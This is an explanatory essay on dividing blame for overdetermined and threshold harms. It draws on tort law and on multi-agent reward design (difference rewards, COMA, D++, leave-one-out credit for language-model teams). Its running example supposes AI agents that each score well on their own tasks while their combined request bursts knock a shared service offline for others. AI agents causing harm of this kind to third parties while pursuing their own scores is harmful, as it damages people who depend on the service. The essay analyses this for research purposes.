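# Overdetermined and threshold harms: dividing blame among agents when no single one makes a difference

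## Overdetermined and threshold harms, with five worked cases

An overdetermined harm is one that would still have happened if any one of certain contributors had not acted, because the rest were enough to cause it. A threshold harm happens only when the combined contributions reach a set level. Lawyers have written about such harms since at least the 1930s, often with fires and poisons as examples. Such harms now also arise among AI agents that share a resource. Suppose five agents, each working for a different customer, all send bursts of requests to a service that can handle bursts from two agents but fails if three or more send them. The service goes down for everyone else who relies on it, though each agent scores well on its own task. No single agent could have prevented the failure by holding back, because the other four would still have overloaded the service.

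Operators of real services describe a similar problem. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg 2025) reports a survey of museums, libraries and archives whose online collections attract bots that gather training data for AI models. Of 43 respondents, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to these bots. Weinberg warns that institutions in trouble were probably more likely to reply. A single bot that visits once a month makes no meaningful difference to a site, but thousands visiting at once can knock it offline.

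In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) found a sharp threshold on a mock server that accepted 50 requests a minute. Uncoordinated agents all finished their work when there were five of them and all failed when there were ten. The threshold was less clear outside the mock server. When the researchers ran 11 coding agents through one real account, three failed, and eight succeeded because their requests happened to be spread out. Two model servers on local hardware, which queue requests internally, each handled ten agents without a failure in the final tests, though one agent had failed in an earlier run. The location of the threshold, and whether a clear one exists, therefore depends largely on how the service works.

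An agent's own score can hide the harm it does to others, so that harm has to be measured separately, even in a case like this one. *CEO Arena* (2026), a simulated market in which AI agents run competing firms, replaces agents in matched runs to separate what an agent earns from its effect on the rest. Private gains there sometimes went along with losses for the market. A developer who applies the same idea to the five agents must assign each one a number, which may be used in a training signal (such as a difference reward, which is built on this kind of replacement) or to decide which agent to switch off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "attribution" to mean working out which agents, and which people or organisations behind them, are causally responsible for an outcome, and warns that some outcomes have no single point of failure. Even without such a point, the service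 failed because of what the five agents did.

### Baselines and marginal contributions

To say what an act added, we have to compare it with a baseline action, the one we imagine in its place. The baseline may be doing nothing, some default act, or proper conduct. For the five agents, a natural baseline is to send the same requests at a steady pace. This might burden them very little, since Agyemang and colleagues think that staggering their 11 agents by five seconds each would have saved all of them.

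*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) supplies a compact notation for what follows. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of economics that studies how to share the gains or costs of a joint activity. Let *N* be the set of all the agents involved and *S* any subset of it. Then v(S) is the harm that would occur if only the agents in *S* acted as they did and all others took the baseline action. Ferey and Dehez write about tort law (the law of civil wrongs), so their baseline is not acting wrongfully. We observe only v(N). Every other value is a judgment about what would have happened, which a court or an engineer has to support with what they know about fires, bridges or servers. By convention v(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty set, because there is no harm to explain when everybody takes the baseline action.

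An agent's marginal contribution to a set of others is the harm it adds to that set, v(S with the agent) minus v(S). An agent has one marginal contribution for each set of other agents, and these can differ. An agent is pivotal, given what a set of others do, if its act determines whether the harm happens. A minimal sufficient set is a set of acts that is enough for the harm but would not be enough if any one act were removed.

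### The five cases

Five small cases show the main patterns. In each, the total harm is 1, and it occurs in full or not at all. The letters follow the order in which the contributors appear.

- TWO FIRES. Two campers, A and B, each let a fire escape. The fires merge and burn down a house. Either alone would have burned it.
- TWO KEYS. Two operators, A and B, each turn a key, and a valve opens and floods a workshop. The valve needs both keys. This harm has a threshold but no redundancy, and it serves as a contrast.
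- POND. Firms A, B and C pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a pond where someone raises salmon. The fish die at 75 units.
- BRIDGE. A, B and C leave weights of 6, 3 and 3 units on a railway bridge. A train weighing 10 units crosses. The bridge gives way at 16, so 6 extra units are enough to bring it down.
- SERVER. Five agents send bursts to a service that fails at three.

In every case except SERVER, the baseline is no contribution at all (no fire escapes, the key isn't turned, nothing is poured, no weight is on the bridge). In SERVER, it is the steady pace described above. Adding up the contributions then gives the values of v(S). In POND, for instance, A and B together pour 80 units, which is lethal, while B and C together pour 60, which is not.

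| Case | Sets with v(S) = 0 | Sets with v(S) = 1 | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWO FIRES | ∅ | {A}, {B}, {A,B} | {A}, {B} |
| TWO KEYS | ∅, {A}, {B} | {A,B} | {A,B} |
| POND | ∅, {A}, {B}, {C}, {B,C} | {A,B}, {A,C}, {A,B,C} | {A,B}, {A,C} |
| BRIDGE | ∅, {B}, {C} | {A}, {A,B}, {A,C}, {B,C}, {A,B,C} | {A}, {B,C} |
| SERVER | every set of two agents or fewer | every set of three agents or more | each of the ten sets of exactly three |

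Firm B's marginal contribution in POND depends on which firms it joins. Alone, B contributes 0, because its 30 units kill nothing. When B joins A, it contributes 1 and is therefore pivotal. When B joins A and C, it contributes 0 again, because their 80 units are already enough to cause the harm.

POND and BRIDGE both come from Ferey and Dehez, who say that every pair of contributors in the bridge example is minimally sufficient. That is false when the weights are 6, 3 and 3, because A is enough without B, so the pair {A,B} is not minimal. Their claim is true of the original example, which they quote in a footnote from Stapleton's *Unnecessary Causes* (2013). There, three people each leave 6 units on a bridge built for 20, and the train again weighs 10, so the bridge collapses under any two of the weights but not under one. Nothing distinguishes the contributors when their weights are equal,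 but with weights of 6, 3 and 3, any rule for dividing blame implies an answer to whether A did more than B.

The tables also depend on the baseline. Suppose each firm in POND has a permit to pour 20 units, and the baseline is the permitted amount instead of nothing. If all three firms keep to their permits, the pond receives 60 units and the salmon live. If only A exceeds its permit, the pond receives 50 + 20 + 20 = 90 units and the salmon die. If only B or only C does, the total is 70 and the salmon live. If B and C both exceed their permits while A keeps to its own, the total is 80 and the salmon die. The outcome for each set of firms now matches the BRIDGE table, even though the chemicals actually in the water are the same as before and only the baseline has changed.

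Changing the quantities can have a similar effect. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes two factories that have each built up a stock of a pollutant that could kill a fish. With 10 kg each, either factory can save the fish by not dumping, as in TWO KEYS. With 20 kg each, one dump is enough to kill it, as in TWO FIRES. *Higher-Order Responsibility* counts neither factory as "counterfactually responsible" in the second case, and calls such outcomes a responsibility gap. This includes outcomes where only one factory dumps, apparently because that factory could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, since the other might have dumped instead. That is a stricter test than asking what would have happened if only that factory had acted differently.

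### Necessary and sufficient acts

Ferey and Dehez sort overdetermined harms by whether each contributor's act is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Agent A's act is necessary if replacing it alone with the baseline removes the harm, so that v(N) − v(N without A) = 1. It is sufficient if the harm still occurs with everyone else at the baseline, so that v({A}) = 1. These tests classify the contributors in the five cases as follows.

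| | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | nobody | both operators in TWO KEYS; firm A in POND |
| Not necessary | both campers in TWO FIRES; A in BRIDGE | B and C in POND; B and C in BRIDGE; all five agents in SERVER |

The typology then pairs these kinds of contributor. The fires case pairs two sufficient but unnecessary acts. The bridge pairs a sufficient but unnecessary act with one that is neither sufficient nor necessary, and the pond pairs a necessary but insufficient act with one that is neither. For pairs in which neither act is sufficient or necessary, Ferey and Dehez use an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law: three people lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain, and the push of any two is enough to send it over the edge. SERVER is the same kind of case. They exclude the pairing in TWO KEYS, because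 two necessary but insufficient acts do not overdetermine anything.

With only two contributors, A cannot be necessary for a harm that B alone is enough to cause. Ferey and Dehez combine a necessary contributor with a sufficient one by adding a third person. A pushes a car with a force of 5, B pushes the same way with 20, C pulls the other way with 15, and a net force of 10 in either direction wrecks it. B or C alone would wreck the car, but together they leave a net force of only 5, so A's push is needed to reach 10. Adding an agent can therefore remove a harm in this example, whereas in all five cases v(S) stays the same or rises as agents join, which makes them easier than some real incidents.

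The many agents in the bottom right cell of the table are not much alike. B in POND can do harm only together with A. B in BRIDGE matters only together with C, since A is sufficient alone. An agent in SERVER can do harm with any two of the others. The minimal sufficient sets record these differences, but the labels "necessary" and "sufficient" do not. The labels also don't show how much redundancy there is. Ferey and Dehez quote an asbestos example from the legal scholar Michael Green, in which a disease needs 100 units of exposure and 21 defendants supply 5 units each. The victim would still have fallen ill if one defendant had supplied nothing, but not if two had. In SERVER, two agents could have held back without saving the service, yet all five agents and all 21 defendants count as neither necessary nor sufficient.

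Even the full table of v(S) leaves out the order of events. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, distinguish duplicative causation, where two factors combine or double up to produce the result, from preemption, where one causal process produces the result first or cuts the other off. In one of their examples, either of two forest fires could destroy a house, and the first burns it down just before the second arrives. The values of v(S) are the same as in TWO FIRES, but most people would say that only the first fire burned the house. The five cases avoid this problem because the contributions act together. The fires merge, for example, and the weights are all on the bridge when the train comes.

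### Cause, blame and payment

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things: whether an agent caused the harm, how much blame it deserves, and what it should pay or what penalty it should face. An agent can deserve blame without having caused the harm, or cause the harm without deserving blame. Ferey and Dehez imagine a man named Smith speeding on a distant highway when the three people push the car off the mountain. Smith has done wrong, but adding him to any set of pushers makes no difference to what happens to the car.

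An agent can also make a difference to a harm without being culpable, and an agent with bad intentions can arrange this. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a system for auditing accidents among AI agents and robots. They consider an insider who issues a harmful command if a certain innocent agent has sent its message, and otherwise behaves well. The harm then depends on the innocent agent's message. Du and Chen accept that this agent is causally involved, but they find an agent culpable only if it also breached a duty, so their reports list duty, breach, causation and harm as separate findings.

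What counts as a cause is disputed. In the lecture *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, the Australian judge Edelman (2015) argues that causation should mean only necessity. Stapleton allows unnecessary contributions to count as causes, then asks separately whether the injury amounts to damage, compared with where the victim would have been had nobody acted wrongfully. Suppose lightning, rather than a careless camper, had started the second fire. The first camper's fire would still have contributed to the burning, but without it the owner would have lost the house anyway, with nobody at fault. On Stapleton's benchmark, that bears on whether the owner suffered damage, but doesn't change the finding that the first fire was a cause. The but-for and NESS tests are rival legal tests of causation and don't address damage.

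Blame depends on facts that v(S) does not contain. One agent in SERVER may have ignored a warning about the limit, while another had no way of knowing that anyone else was using the service. Swapping the two agents would leave every entry in the table unchanged, so anyone who wants to blame the first agent more must appeal to the warning, which the table does not include.

If the victim has a right to full compensation, the agents' payments must add up to the whole harm, here 1. Blame has no such constraint. Du and Chen's degrees of responsibility need not sum to 1, and they say explicitly that these are not shares. The Shapley value, which averages marginal contributions, does divide the whole. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) connects a weighted version of it to the Restatement's procedure, which apportions damages first by causation and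 then by responsibility. Penalties meant to discourage bursts need not add up to the harm. An AI agent has no money of its own, so in practice its operator pays or the agent gets a lower score in training, and five score reductions can total more or less than the harm.

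## Why a difference reward assigns every agent zero

Someone training the five agents in SERVER has one outcome, a failed service, but needs five training signals. The easiest choice is to give every agent the same score. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) explained why this works badly in large teams and proposed an early form of the difference reward. They had in mind systems such as groups of planetary rovers and communication networks, where many agents learn at once by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) with little or no central control.

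Let G(z) be the score of the whole system when the agents' joint behaviour is *z*. The difference reward for agent *i* is

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i),

where "without i" means that the baseline action replaces what *i* did, while everyone else's actions stay as they were. G is a score, so more is better. For blame we count harm instead, and the formula becomes v(N) − v(N without i), the agent's marginal contribution to the set of all the others. Courts make the same calculation when they apply the but-for test.

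### What the subtraction achieves

Wolpert and Tumer wanted any action that raises an agent's own reward to raise G too, and they call a reward with this property factored. The difference reward is factored because agent *i*'s action doesn't affect the subtracted term, where the baseline action replaces it. If *i* changes its behaviour and G rises by 3, D_i also rises by 3. A driver's own travel time is not factored with respect to the total for all drivers, because a driver may save a minute by joining a crowded motorway and delay the others by more than a minute in total. Factoredness concerns only G, and Wolpert and Tumer point out that an agent pursuing a factored reward can still do any amount of damage to other agents' rewards.

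They also wanted each agent's reward to clearly reflect its own behaviour. They called this learnability and measured it as how much the reward changes when the agent acts differently, divided by how much it changes when the others do. Giving every agent G is trivially factored, but in a large team the others' effects on G far outweigh any one agent's. Subtracting G(z without i) removes much of this noise, because what the others did appears in both terms. In general, no reward can be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable.

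*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) simulates 100 agents choosing among six sections of beach, each with a capacity of six. A section with *x* visitors has a utility of x·e^(−x/6), which peaks at six visitors, and G is the sum over the sections. A visitor affects only one section, so the other five cancel out of its difference reward. The sixth visitor to a section gets about +0.03 and the seventh about −0.03. Agents that learned from difference rewards reached a higher total utility than agents that all received G.

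### Defaults, averages and learned baselines

Versions of the difference reward vary in what they subtract. The wonderful life utility, named after Frank Capra's film, subtracts the score computed with the agent's action replaced by a fixed default, as if the agent "had never existed". In the original version, Wolpert and Tumer take the record of what happened, set everything the agent could have affected to zero, and compute G again, without working out how events would really have unfolded.

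The aristocrat utility instead takes the score and subtracts its average over the agent's possible actions, holding the others' actions fixed. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, report that under mild approximations this is the most learnable reward of the difference type. They tested it on a problem where each agent decides whether to include its one faulty sensor, and the goal is to bring the average error of the included sensors as close to zero as possible. Agents that all received G struggled to learn. Agents with the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 agents they beat a simple greedy search by a factor of up to twenty. However, the average can be hard to compute.

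COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, estimates that average with a neural network. As Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, note, an ordinary difference reward needs an extra simulation for each agent and a default action that can be hard to choose. COMA trains a network, the critic, to estimate Q(s,u), the total future score to expect when the agents take the joint action *u* in state *s*. The signal for agent *a* is then

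A^a = Q(s,u) − Σ π(u′) Q(s, u with u′ in place of a's action),

where the sum runs over the actions u′ open to *a*, and π(u′) is the probability that *a* chooses each one. This has the same form as the aristocrat utility. In the combat game StarCraft, where each unit saw only part of the field, COMA did significantly better on average than the other methods of its kind that Foerster and colleagues tried.

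The estimates can go wrong as teams grow. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) found that COMA learned well with three simulated rovers but struggled with eight. It also struggled in a hunting task when they added agents, they suspect because the critic has to be accurate even for actions that the agents seldom try. A small non-zero value from COMA may therefore be just estimation error.

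### The five cases, and a count of active agents

We know v(S) exactly for the five cases. Replacing one contributor at a time with the baseline gives these differences.

| Case | Difference for each contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| TWO FIRES | A 0, B 0 | 0 |
| TWO KEYS | A 1, B 1 | 2 |
| POND | A 1, B 0, C 0 | 1 |
| BRIDGE | A 0, B 0, C 0 | 0 |
| SERVER | 0 for all five agents | 0 |

The harm is 1 in every case, but the total blame is 0, 1 or 2. POND happens to give the right total, but the division is still odd. Firm A gets all the blame because it is the only firm whose absence would have saved the fish, yet A's 50 units would have killed nothing without 30 more from B or C.

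In SERVER we can also vary how many agents send bursts while the rest send at a steady pace. An agent at the steady pace always has a difference of zero, since its action is already the baseline.

| Agents sending bursts | Harm | Difference for each of them | Total blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

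When fewer than three agents send bursts, the zeros are right because the service stays up. With three, each agent could have saved the service by holding back, so the same failure counts three times. Adding a fourth reduces the total blame from 3 to 0, even though the service still fails and one more agent has helped to overload it. The drop is bigger in larger groups. In Green's asbestos example, where the disease needs 100 units of exposure, 20 defendants who each contributed 5 units would have a total blame of 20. Adding a twenty-first would reduce it to 0.

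The same pattern appears when the outcome is good. Proper and Tumer (2013), in *Graphical Models in Continuous Domains for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a team of rovers that scores only when at least *N* of them observe a point of interest at the same time. With fewer than *N* in range, each rover's difference reward for that point is zero. With exactly *N*, each gets the full score. With more than *N*, each of the *N* nearest gets only the small amount by which the observation would have been worse if a rover further away had replaced it, and the rest get nothing.

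The problem can arise without a sharp threshold. On the beach, total utility is highest with 70 agents on one section and six on each of the other five. The section with 70 visitors has almost no utility, about 2.2 less than a section with six. But removing one visitor would change that utility by only about 0.0001, and the difference rewards of all 70 add up to less than 0.01 in size.

### What the zero means

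A difference of zero is correct if an engineer wants to know whether slowing down agent 3 alone would have saved the service, because it would not have. A total of 3 is also acceptable if we only want to train the agents. At exactly three bursts, each agent could have prevented the failure, and the definition of factoredness doesn't require the rewards to add up to any particular total.

The five zeros are misleading if read as a finding about the five agents together. Each zero assumes that the other four agents still send bursts, but the service survives only if at most two do, a case none of the five calculations covers. If a power cut had brought the service down while the agents were working, each agent's difference would also be zero. The five numbers therefore cannot distinguish a failure that the agents caused entirely from one that they had nothing to do with. To tell these apart,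 we need v(S) for smaller sets of agents. When harms add up, as when each firm kills the fish in its own pond, the individual differences do sum to the total harm, which may be why it's tempting to add them in other cases.

Choosing a different baseline changes the result for some agents but not others. In POND, firms B and C pour 60 units between them, so firm A's blame is 1 if its imagined alternative is under 15 units and 0 if it is 15 or more. Firm B's blame is 0 whatever its imagined alternative, because A and C already pour 80. The same is true of every agent in SERVER. If the others' acts are enough to cause the harm whatever agent *i* does, then the harm is 1 for each of *i*'s possible actions, so any average over those actions is also 1 and the difference is 0.

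The aristocrat utility therefore has the same problem. If an agent takes the harmful action with probability *p* and the baseline action otherwise, subtracting the average outcome over its possible actions leaves (1 − *p*) times the ordinary difference. With *p* = 1/2, an operator in TWO KEYS who turned the key would get 1/2 instead of 1, but a camper in TWO FIRES would still get 0. COMA can do better only when the agent's action changes what the others do at a later step.

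The answer changes if the baseline is an action that also stops the other agents. If camper A's alternative is to control her own fire and put out B's, the house survives and her difference is 1. But any passer-by who had enough water and did nothing would also get a difference of 1. The calculation then measures what someone could have prevented instead of what they did, so it no longer separates the people who started fires from the people who watched.

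Wolpert and Tumer's definition of a factored reward creates a more general obstacle. When one agent changes its action, its reward must move in the same direction as G, and must not change if G doesn't. While four agents send bursts, G is the same whether or not the fifth does, so every factored reward must give the fifth agent the same value in both cases. We could add a flat penalty of 0.2 for any agent whenever the other agents' bursts are enough to bring down the service. This keeps the reward factored, and when all five agents send bursts, the penalties add up to 1. But an agent that held back while the other four sent bursts would also be penalized 0.2. A reward that penalizes only the agents that took part therefore can't be factored here.

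### D++ and imagined copies

Below the threshold there is a different difficulty, which matters when the agents are supposed to succeed. If a task needs three rovers and only one turns up, its difference reward is zero, so it never learns that it was in the right place. Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, dealt with this by adding imagined copies of the agent until the score changes. In the form that Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give, the reward for agent *i* with *n* copies is

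D++(i,n) = [G(z with n copies of i added) − G(z)] / n.

Suppose a point is worth 1 and needs three observers. Adding one copy of a lone rover changes nothing, while adding two completes the observation, so the reward is (1 − 0)/2 = 1/2. If two rovers are there, one copy is enough and each rover gets 1. Dividing by *n*, the number of copies added, thus makes the signal stronger as the team gets closer to the required number. The ordinary difference reward is the special case *n* = −1, which removes rover i: [G(z without i) − G(z)]/(−1) = G(z) − G(z without i). The method computes both rewards and uses the higher one, so the rovers still get a signal when exactly three have arrived.

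Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated robots and 10 points of interest, where each point needed either three or six observers. Neural networks controlled the robots, and an evolutionary algorithm put the networks into random teams and kept those that scored best. Further tests used nine robots of different types and 15 points. D++ outperformed both the ordinary difference reward and giving every robot G. Those two rewards had more trouble when the task needed more robots at once or a mixture of types. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) also uses the rover task as a benchmark, again with a minimum number of observers for each point.

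Applied to harm, D++ works as a kind of warning. If one agent in SERVER sends bursts, adding two copies of it would bring the service down, so its value is 1/2. If two agents send bursts, each has a value of 1. The service has not failed in either case, so these values measure how near the agents are to the threshold rather than who is to blame. Their usefulness also depends on the copies being realistic. In POND, firm B and two copies of it would pour 90 units and kill the fish, but the only other real firm of B's size is C, and B and C together kill nothing. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, address a similar weakness in mixed teams of rovers, where copies of one rover cannot replace a rover of another type. Their rovers instead learn which types of hypothetical partner to add, and this outperformed choosing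 the types at random by over 40%.

When all five agents in SERVER send bursts, D++ assigns each of them zero. The service is already down, so adding copies of an agent changes nothing, and (1 − 1)/*n* is 0 for every positive *n*. Zerbel and Tumer say that D++ gives no guidance once enough agents have coordinated, and they recommend using it together with the ordinary difference reward, but that reward is also zero above the threshold.

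For an overdetermined harm, we need to do the opposite and imagine removing other agents. Since the agents in SERVER are interchangeable, we can do this by putting n = −3 into the formula, though this goes beyond the original use of D++. Removing an agent and two others saves the service, so each of the five agents gets (0 − 1)/(−3) = 1/3. These shares are no longer zero, but they add up to 5/3. When the agents differ, we also have to choose which others to remove. In BRIDGE, A's weight becomes decisive if we remove B or C, while B's becomes decisive only if we remove A and leave C in place. Methods based on causal models search for such changes, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values average over what the others might have done.

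### Leave-one-out credit in teams of language models

Developers who train teams of language models use the same subtraction, often calling it leave-one-out credit. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (CCPO), Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use it to train pairs of models on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. To find the Thinker's credit, they have the Solver answer the same problem alone and subtract that score from the pair's score.

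If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker's credit is 1 when only the pair succeeds, −1 when only the unaided Solver does, and 0 when both succeed or both fail. Li and colleagues read a positive value as help, and anything else as a sign that the agent was redundant or harmful. This makes sense when both succeed, since a Thinker that added nothing shouldn't share in the reward. It is more doubtful when both fail. The Thinker may have written nonsense that would have misled any Solver, while this Solver would have got the problem wrong anyway. Calling that Thinker redundant is like calling one of the fires in TWO FIRES redundant when it was enough to burn down the house.

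A zero credit can become nonzero in training, because CCPO rescales the credits and then compares several attempts at the same problem. If the Thinker helped in one of four attempts and made no difference in the other three, those three get negative signals, but if it did damage in that one attempt, the other three get positive signals. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so it instead gets a blend of the pair's score and its own unaided score.

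On the MATH500 test, CCPO scored between 1.0 and 2.2 percentage points higher than a shared reward for all four models in the main comparison. Elsewhere the results were mixed, and on one other test a model's accuracy was 57.5% with the shared reward and 45% with CCPO. These are single runs with two agents, so the small differences may not mean much. Li and colleagues warn that leaving out one role at a time can give biased credit when the agents' contributions interact strongly, as they do in a threshold case.

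Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object to removing agents for a different reason in *The Trace Is the State*. Deleting an agent changes what the later agents read, so the result measures the value of the agent's presence rather than the value of its message. The error is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it preserves the ranking of those messages but distorts the comparisons between agents that blame depends on. Their method, C3, returns to the point where the agent wrote its message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to the end. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives, which is a leave-one-out calculation over messages instead of agents.

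With four continuations per alternative, C3's rankings correlated at 0.69 with reference rankings from 16 continuations, compared with 0.29 for a trained critic. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists C3 as the only method it covers that estimates the credit of single messages by such interventions, and notes that longer runs and more messages require more computation. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, CREDIT, which replays how agents acquire, pass on and use information, once with a query for that information and once without.

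Suppose five models answer a question by majority vote and all five are wrong. Removing any one of them leaves four wrong votes, so the subtraction in CCPO would give everyone zero. Replacing one model's answer, as in C3, would also leave the majority wrong. If the models speak in turn and read one another's answers, an early correct answer may persuade the later models, and C3 would capture this because it re-runs everything that follows. If they vote without seeing each other's answers, changing one answer can't affect the others, so a unanimous mistake gives none of them any credit or blame.

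## The but-for test, its exceptions in court and the NESS test

A judge deciding whether a careless act caused an injury usually starts with the but-for test. An act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, all else being equal. That means the agent's marginal contribution to the full set of actors must be 1. The difference reward measures the same quantity, so no act counts as a cause under the but-for test either in TWO FIRES, BRIDGE or SERVER. As Ferey and Dehez observe, the test does not count what an agent adds to any smaller set.

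Courts normally use proper conduct as the baseline. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American casebook, introduces the but-for test with *Garrison v. Deschutes County* (2002), in which a man unloading rubbish from his truck fell 14.5 feet onto a concrete slab. He argued, among other things, that the county should have put up a warning sign. The Oregon Supreme Court considered what would have happened if there had been one. The man and his wife had already discussed the danger of the drop, so a sign would have changed nothing, and its absence did not cause the fall.

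In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia illustrated the but-for test with a baseball game. If the first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, it would be odd to say that it did. But the 5–2 game has the same structure as SERVER, because the team needed three runs to win and scored five. None of the five runs passes the test, although the team won because of them.

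The but-for test can also count too many things as causes. *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, a 2021 UK Supreme Court ruling on insurance, gives the example of a cargo lost at sea. The loss would not have happened but for the decision to build the ship, or the buyer's decision to order the goods. Courts therefore add a second requirement, proximate cause, which excludes remote or accidental connections. This requirement only narrows down the causes that pass the but-for test, so it doesn't help with an overdetermined harm, where there may be none.

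### Merged fires and the "substantial factor"

American courts faced this problem in railway cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St Paul & Sault Ste Marie Railway* (1920), from Minnesota, and *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), from Wisconsin, a railway's fire joined another fire before burning the plaintiff's property. Both courts were willing to hold the railway liable even if the other fire alone would have done the same damage. The Wisconsin court said the railway would not be liable if the other fire had a natural origin and was therefore nobody's fault, but the Minnesota court made no such exception.

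The jury in *Anderson* had to decide whether the railway's fire had been a material or substantial element in the damage. The first Restatement of Torts adopted similar wording. It allowed a jury to find negligence a "substantial factor" when the negligence and an innocent cause each set in motion a force that was enough to do the harm. This gives a sensible answer in TWO FIRES. But courts later used the phrase in many cases with several causes and no redundancy, and as CALI notes, "substantial" has no fixed meaning.

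Courts in asbestos cases differ on what counts as a substantial factor in causing the disease. In some states every exposure counts, however small, according to *Causation Giving Teeth to the Substantial Factor Analysis*, a review by the law firm FBT Gibbons. California courts require a contribution that is more than negligible or theoretical.

The Third Restatement dropped the phrase in 2010. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts accepted the Restatement's reasons and returned to the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. That seems right for cases like TWO KEYS, where there are two causes and the but-for test identifies both. The test fails when causes are redundant, and a court needs a special rule only for those cases.

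### Section 27 and its European counterpart

The Third Restatement makes the but-for test the general rule, with an exception in section 27. When two or more causes are at work at the time of the harm and each would have been enough without the others, each counts as a factual cause. In the official illustration, two campers' fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. TWO FIRES is a version of this case.

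Read alone, that rule would not cover SERVER, where no single agent's bursts are enough. The official comments extend it to what they call multiple sufficient causal sets. In their example of the car on the mountain, each of the three people who push it is a cause. The comments add that an act can belong to every sufficient set, as firm A's does in POND, without disqualifying any of those sets. For poisons with a threshold dose, every exposure before the victim fell ill counts as a cause, even if the total went well over the threshold.

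The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules from 2005, are narrower on this point. Under article 3:102, each of several activities is a cause if each alone would have caused the damage at the same time. That covers TWO FIRES but not SERVER or POND. Article 3:105 may cover some of the remaining cases. If it is certain that no activity caused the entire damage or any identifiable part of it, those that probably contributed are presumed to have caused equal shares. If this article applies, each agent in SERVER would be liable for 1/5 of the harm, and each firm in POND for 1/3, although A poured 50 units and the others 30. BRIDGE fits neither article well, because A's weight was enough alone and the other two were not.

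Courts seldom use the multiple-sufficient-causes approach, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health-law centre at Harvard, which also reported that some people were urging the American Law Institute to abandon it. Section 27 establishes that each of the merged fires is a cause but does not cover damages, which the Institute left to a separate volume on remedies. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, describes how a 2022 draft of that volume treated two causes of the same loss.

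| | The other cause is also a wrong | The other cause is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both act at the same time | Both wrongdoers can be liable | No position |
| The other comes later, but before trial | The first wrongdoer pays for the continuing loss, the second does not | The wrongdoer pays only for the loss up to the innocent event |

The drafters took no position on cases where one of the simultaneous causes is innocent, because two of their principles conflict. The first is that a wrongdoer should repair all the natural consequences of the wrong, and the second is that a wrongdoer should not have to pay for a loss that nature would have caused anyway. If lightning starts the second fire, the owner of the house has a claim under the first principle but not under the second. This conflict could matter a good deal when AI agents overload a service, since part of the load may come from ordinary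 visitors who did nothing wrong.

Sebok also doubts that the rules for later events are consistent. Suppose a careless cyclist ends the career of a basketball player who has five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A year later, just before the trial, a doctor's malpractice causes an injury that would also have ended the player's career. The cyclist owes $5 million. If the later event had been a disease with the same effect, the cyclist would owe only $1 million. Sebok cannot see why the disease should reduce what the cyclist owes when the malpractice does not, and suspects that the rule about natural events goes too far. The American Law Institute (2026) announced that its members approved the finished volume in May 2026.

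### Arch, Burrage and Paroline

In *Arch*, the UK Supreme Court considered a harm with far more contributors. Many businesses had insurance against losses that followed a case of notifiable disease within 25 miles of their premises. When the government ordered them to close in March 2020, Covid-19 had spread across most of the country. The insurers argued that the closures would have happened even without the cases inside any particular 25-mile circle, so those cases had not caused the losses. The same argument applied to every circle, so if the court had accepted it, hardly any business with such a policy could have recovered anything.

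The court rejected the argument, relying partly on an example from Stapleton. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the destruction of the bus. The judges said much the same of company directors who vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. They also found older insurance cases in which failing the but-for test had not ruled out cover. In one, an Australian firm of solicitors faced 39 claims, and its policy covered the costs of defending only three. The insurer had to pay those costs even where the same work also helped the firm defend the other 36.

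QBE, one of the insurers, proposed a more moderate test. It would have compared all the cases inside the circle, as a group, with all those outside it and asked whether the two groups had a similar effect. The UK Supreme Court replied that such weighing might make sense if the loss could be divided between groups of cases, but a closure order cannot be divided. The loss was therefore either covered or not.

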